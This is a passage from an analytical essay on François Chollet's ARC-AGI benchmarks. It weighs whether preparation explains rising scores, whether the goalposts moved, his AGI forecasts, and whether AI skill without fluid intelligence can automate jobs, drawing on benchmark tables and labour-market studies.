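ARC Prize believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. Its best evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The testers gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colors, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's color code. This shows that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but not how much that raised its score.

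The contest entries show that special preparation can raise scores a great deal. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the 2025 winner relied heavily on synthetic puzzles, and Chen's 91.25% also came from a system entered in a contest for this one test. High scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles don't guarantee success on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may be due to the harness, and the games also require exploration, which the puzzles do not.

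Preparation is a weaker explanation for the results on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation published only 25 games and made the hidden ones harder and different in kind. A company could still have built hundreds of similar games between March and September, and little is publicly known about how OpenAI trained Astra. General indexes of its ability also differed, with Artificial Analysis rating Astra level with its predecessor and Epoch AI ranking it first.

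But older models already had much of the ability. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan their moves. Claude Opus 4.8, with Claude Fable 5 replaying the games that went badly, scored about 99% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. The researchers supplied the method, but the models had to work out the rules. Astra then did something similar without those instructions.

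Both explanations are probably true to some degree. Preparation may account for a good part of the rise on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, a model could have learned from preparation how to approach unfamiliar games in general, but it still had to discover the particulars of each hidden game. These results come close to the "critical mass of cases" that Chollet told Patel would change his mind about language models. Scores on the first day of a new benchmark would help show how much preparation matters, because nobody can have trained for it, and leading models started near zero on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

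### Whether the goalposts moved

Each time models pass a test, ARC Prize releases a harder one and says AGI has not arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses independent judges in general of moving the goalposts in this way. In the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, one user predicted that Chollet would answer every success by saying companies had gamed the test and then releasing the next version. Another, firestar464, replied that Chollet had never suggested it would go otherwise, and that the idea is to keep making benchmarks until one measures reasoning well.

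The timing mostly supports Chollet. ARC Prize was running a preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, well before models came close to saturating ARC-AGI-2, so it did not invent ARC-AGI-3's games to escape an embarrassing result. His definition of intelligence has stayed essentially the same since 2019. He never treated a pass on any one test as sufficient for AGI, and he changed his description of the models after o3.

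The charge is stronger against the next version. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and to focus it on an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. The earlier tests were fair because ordinary people could pass them. Most people rarely invent anything important, so a test of invention that ordinary people fail would set a higher bar than human-level intelligence.

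### His forecasts

In 2024 Chollet thought language models were holding AGI back. He said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted the remark in October 2026, a month after Astra came out, but it is not a comment on current models.

In 2025, as reasoning models improved, Chollet cut his estimate of the time until AGI to about five years, or around 2030. In March 2026 he gave the "early 2030s". His forecast hardly moved between the two, while models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from almost zero to near the maximum. That would make sense if he thought preparation for the test explained much of the rise.

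Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra led Chollet to bring his AGI forecast forward and that he described progress as twice as fast as he had predicted. He had expected ARC-AGI-3 to last about a year, or less if companies targeted it as he believed they had targeted ARC-AGI-2, according to posts in the thread where intenex commented. It lasted a little over five months. His AGI forecast uses ARC Prize's definition of AGI and is separate from his predictions about jobs.

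## Whether stored skill can automate work and transform the economy

Chollet forecasts what machines will be able to learn when he predicts AGI, but what employers will do with those machines when he predicts the effect on jobs. AI could "transform the economy" by putting many people out of work, making output grow much faster, or earning a lot of money for the companies that sell it. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a company could earn billions by selling AI to every law firm in the country while the firms kept all their lawyers and handled the same number of cases.

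Chollet told Patel that for years he had expected the scaling up of deep learning to "keep paying off" financially, even though it would not lead to AGI. *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallás, 2026) cites a figure from Stanford's AI Index of $581.7 billion for global corporate investment in AI in 2025, up 130%. Investment reflects what companies hope to earn, so this figure is not evidence of lost jobs or faster growth.

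### The argument in steps

Chollet's answers to Patel supply most of an argument about jobs, which goes roughly like this:

1. Stored skill can automate only work that somebody can describe in advance.
2. Most jobs bring something new every day.
3. A system that only stores skills fails when it meets something new.
4. Such a system therefore automates tasks without replacing workers.

Chollet supported the first step with a point about evolution. Many insects get by on genetically fixed behavior. If the human environment had been predictable enough for that, he said, people would have evolved fixed behavior too and would not need intelligence. He also compared life to a strategy game in which fog hides part of the map. A player with a complete and permanent map could memorize the route between every pair of points, but in life the map keeps changing, so memorized routes stop working.

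Patel asked when in the day a Google programmer does something that a stored template could not cover. Chollet answered that every day of every person's life is full of novelty, and pointed out that Patel had never been in that room or interviewed him before. He called software development a good example of a job with constant novelty. When Patel asked how soon a boss would notice that a new programmer was really a language model, Chollet said it would probably be on the first day.

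His example for the third step was a self-driving car that works in the San Francisco Bay Area. He said it would fail in London, where people drive on the left, and even in New York, because developers have to train it for each environment.

When Patel imagined AI automating remote jobs such as programming within five years, Chollet predicted that "there will be more software engineers than there are today, not fewer." That prediction can be checked in June 2029. In July 2026 he predicted that AI would have a minimal effect on the labor market as a whole. By then he had been saying for a year and a half that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence, so the later prediction can't rest entirely on his 2024 argument, which assumes a system with none.

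### Recording every remote worker

Patel's best challenge was a thought experiment in which a company records the screen of every remote worker and trains a model on the recordings. The model then does all their jobs, leaving them unemployed and producing trillions of dollars' worth of output. Patel asked whether that would still be memorization.

Chollet said that "with memorization you can automate almost anything as long as it's a static distribution". A static distribution is a range of situations that stays the same, so training can cover it in advance. When Patel asked whether most jobs are like that, Chollet said there were potentially "many jobs you could automate away like this", and that doing so would be economically valuable but would not produce intelligence.

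This large concession is hard to reconcile with his remark ten minutes earlier that a boss would spot the language model on the first day. He may have meant that some jobs are routine and others, like programming, are not. Either way, in 2024 he was claiming that a system without intelligence would fail wherever the work changes, not that it could not change the economy.

How much that protects workers depends on what counts as new. What is new to one worker is often routine for the occupation. If a million people do the same job, and each meets a certain odd situation once in a career of 10,000 working days, it will surprise every one of them. But it will happen to about 100 of them every day, and a year of everyone's recordings will contain about 25,000 examples for a model to train on. Chollet's remark about the unfamiliar room has the same weakness, because people walk into unfamiliar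 rooms all the time.

Changes that are new to everybody support Chollet's argument better. When a government rewrites its tax code, no accountant has experience of filing under the new rules. A developer can retrain the model, but only after people have done the new work and produced recordings of it, so some of the accountants who lose their jobs in Patel's scenario would have to stay on. If the model can learn the new rules from a few hundred worked cases, a small group of specialists could supply the whole profession. If it needs millions of cases, most of the accountants will still be busy when the rules change again. Learning efficiency, which is what Chollet means by intelligence, would then determine how many people keep their jobs.

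Frequent retraining therefore works well when change is slow or local, but poorly when it is fast and affects everyone. Self-driving cars mostly face slow change. Chollet is right that a car that needs separate training for each city isn't very intelligent, but a company can train it for one city after another, and streets don't change much from month to month. Such a car could replace a taxi driver in San Francisco even if it couldn't drive in London.

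### From tasks to jobs

Even if the first three steps are true, the conclusion about workers does not follow, because a machine that can't do anybody's whole job can still reduce the number of people an employer needs.

Let $s$ be the share of an occupation's working hours that software takes over, and suppose the software costs almost nothing. Each worker can then produce $1/(1-s)$ times as much as before. If customers now buy $D$ times as much, the number of workers changes from $N_0$ to $N_1$:

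$$\frac{N_1}{N_0} = D(1-s)$$

If the software takes over half the hours and sales stay the same, employers need only half the workers, even though the software could not fully replace any one of them. If sales double, employers need all the workers, and if sales triple, they need 50% more. If the software takes over 90% of the hours, sales have to rise tenfold to keep everyone employed.

Chollet's forecast of more software engineers therefore needs an assumption about how much more software people will want once it gets cheaper, which his reply to Patel did not include. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, also suggests that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. Whether that happens depends on customer demand as well as on what the models can do.

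Stored skill could also speed up growth for a while. Suppose software took over half of all working hours in the economy, and the people it displaced found equally productive work in the other half. Ignoring everything except labor, output would double. Spread over 20 years, that would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. The boost would end once the software had taken over all the work it could, and further growth would depend on people or on machines that can learn new work. The most defensible version of the claim that skill without fluid intelligence cannot transform the economy is probably that such a system could make the economy much larger once, but could not keep extending itself to new kinds of work.

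### Whether the models still fit the description

A system that only stores skills will fail at new tasks almost by definition, but it is much less clear that today's models only store skills. In 2024 Chollet said that programmers used language models in place of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and that they mostly copied code snippets for common actions. He said he used generative AI very little in his own programming.

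That is a poor description of programming now. Rachitsky (2026) reports in *Coding is solved—now what do we do?* that Simon Willison, a software engineer for 27 years, thinks the past year changed the work more than all the earlier years combined. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can install and test software by itself and troubleshoot problems it sees on the screen. Astra also worked out the rules of unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3, which a pure store of templates could not do.

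A defender of the argument can adopt a weaker premise, that models handle novelty well only where something can check their answers. Marcus expects roughly this. He predicted that Astra would have "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and would perform best in fields where answers can be verified. The weaker premise is plausible, and it would protect a good deal of work from automation, such as choosing a manager, because no quick test can show whether a company has hired the right one.

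But it gives little protection to programmers, who can often check code by running it. Chollet used software development as his example of a job full of novelty, but it is also one of the easier jobs to check. His forecast about software engineers now looks more likely to be wrong than his general prediction about the labor market.

### Astra's scores on working tasks

GPT-6 Astra is a partial test of Chollet's argument. If trouble with novelty was the main limit on models' performance at work, a model that suddenly became much better at handling novelty should also have become much better at work.

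On ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as high on ARC-AGI-3 as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its gains on other tests were much smaller. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the two models tied on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, science, coding and office work. Astra gained two points on a separate index of coding agents while using a third as many tokens. Lee reports a four-point gain on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI reports a larger gain on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, where Astra also cut the time per task from about 75 minutes to about 40.

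| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Intelligence Index, at launch | 61 | 61 |
| Coding Agent Index | 65 | 67 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% |

The tie on the Intelligence Index dates from launch day. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* now lists Astra at 57 on a revised index, so that score is not comparable with Sol's 61.

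The tie also reflects gains and losses that roughly cancel out. One of the firm's tests, AA-Briefcase, simulates projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of source files. Astra gained about 80 points on it, measured in Elo, the rating system used in chess. It lost about 80 points on GDPval-AA, which covers economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. On the standard Elo scale, an 80-point lead means winning about 61% of direct comparisons, so neither change is trivial. Astra's scores also fell by two or three points on several other tests, including one of customer support.

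The news site EconoTimes pointed out in October that OpenAI had published no result of its own for Astra on the original GDPval, the company's dataset that Artificial Analysis adapted to make GDPval-AA. This leaves a gap in the case for calling Astra AGI, because OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economic work.

These results are evidence against the simplest version of Chollet's argument, in which novelty is the main obstacle to automating work, but the evidence is not very strong. The tests of work are fixed sets of tasks, and on Chollet's account a developer can reach a high score on a fixed task with stored skill. Sol may have earned most of the points that stored skill can earn, while Astra had few chances on these tests to show that it copes better with surprises. Part of the leap on ARC-AGI-3 also came from the harness, which held Sol back. And being good at small games with fixed rules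 may not carry over to office work.

A better experiment would give both models the same job for several months and compare them in the days after a procedure changes. If Chollet is right about what intelligence is for, Astra's advantage should be largest then.

### What has happened to jobs

So far AI's effect on total employment looks small. Fortune (2026) reported in May on studies that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had compiled. A National Bureau of Economic Research working paper found no meaningful change in total employment from AI adoption. In four surveys used by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, more than 90% of firms estimated that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. A Census Bureau study found modest changes, split almost equally between increases and decreases. In April the Yale Budget Lab described the labor market as largely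 stable.

Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and has an interest in calming fears about jobs, so its selection deserves some suspicion. But Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, came to a similar conclusion in July, finding no material rise in US unemployment from AI. This puts him at odds with his chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has repeatedly warned of heavy white-collar job losses. In September the economist Smith (2026) still argued in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* that human labor was "alive and well".

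The exception in the Andreessen Horowitz collection was a Stanford study of early-career workers. An effect on beginners would fit the idea of stored skill fairly well, since employers tend to give beginners the tasks that are easiest to describe in advance. It would fit less well with Chollet's claim that a boss would spot the language model on the first day, because Patel's example was a graduate in a first programming job.

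The evidence on software jobs is less clear. Pallás points out that job postings for software engineers peaked before ChatGPT existed. AI chatbots therefore cannot have started the decline, though they may have deepened it. Postings also measure openings rather than employment, so they do not directly test Chollet's forecast of more engineers by 2029.

Chollet predicted small effects, but slow adoption would also produce them. Fortune (2025) notes that computers did not become common in offices until nearly ten years after their debut, and took even longer to change how people worked. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he takes the prospect of self-improving AI seriously and expects future jobs to be radically different. His short-term forecast is much the same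 as Chollet's but does not depend on a theory of intelligence.

The data are even less decisive because a survey in early 2026 that looks back three years mostly covers models that had little or no fluid intelligence by Chollet's standard. The results fit his account of those models, but they can't show what Astra and its successors will do once companies have reorganized around them.

If slow adoption is the bottleneck, companies that use AI wherever they can should already need far fewer people for the same output. If novelty is the bottleneck, they should still need people to handle cases that are new to the models, and those people should be busiest just after something changes.
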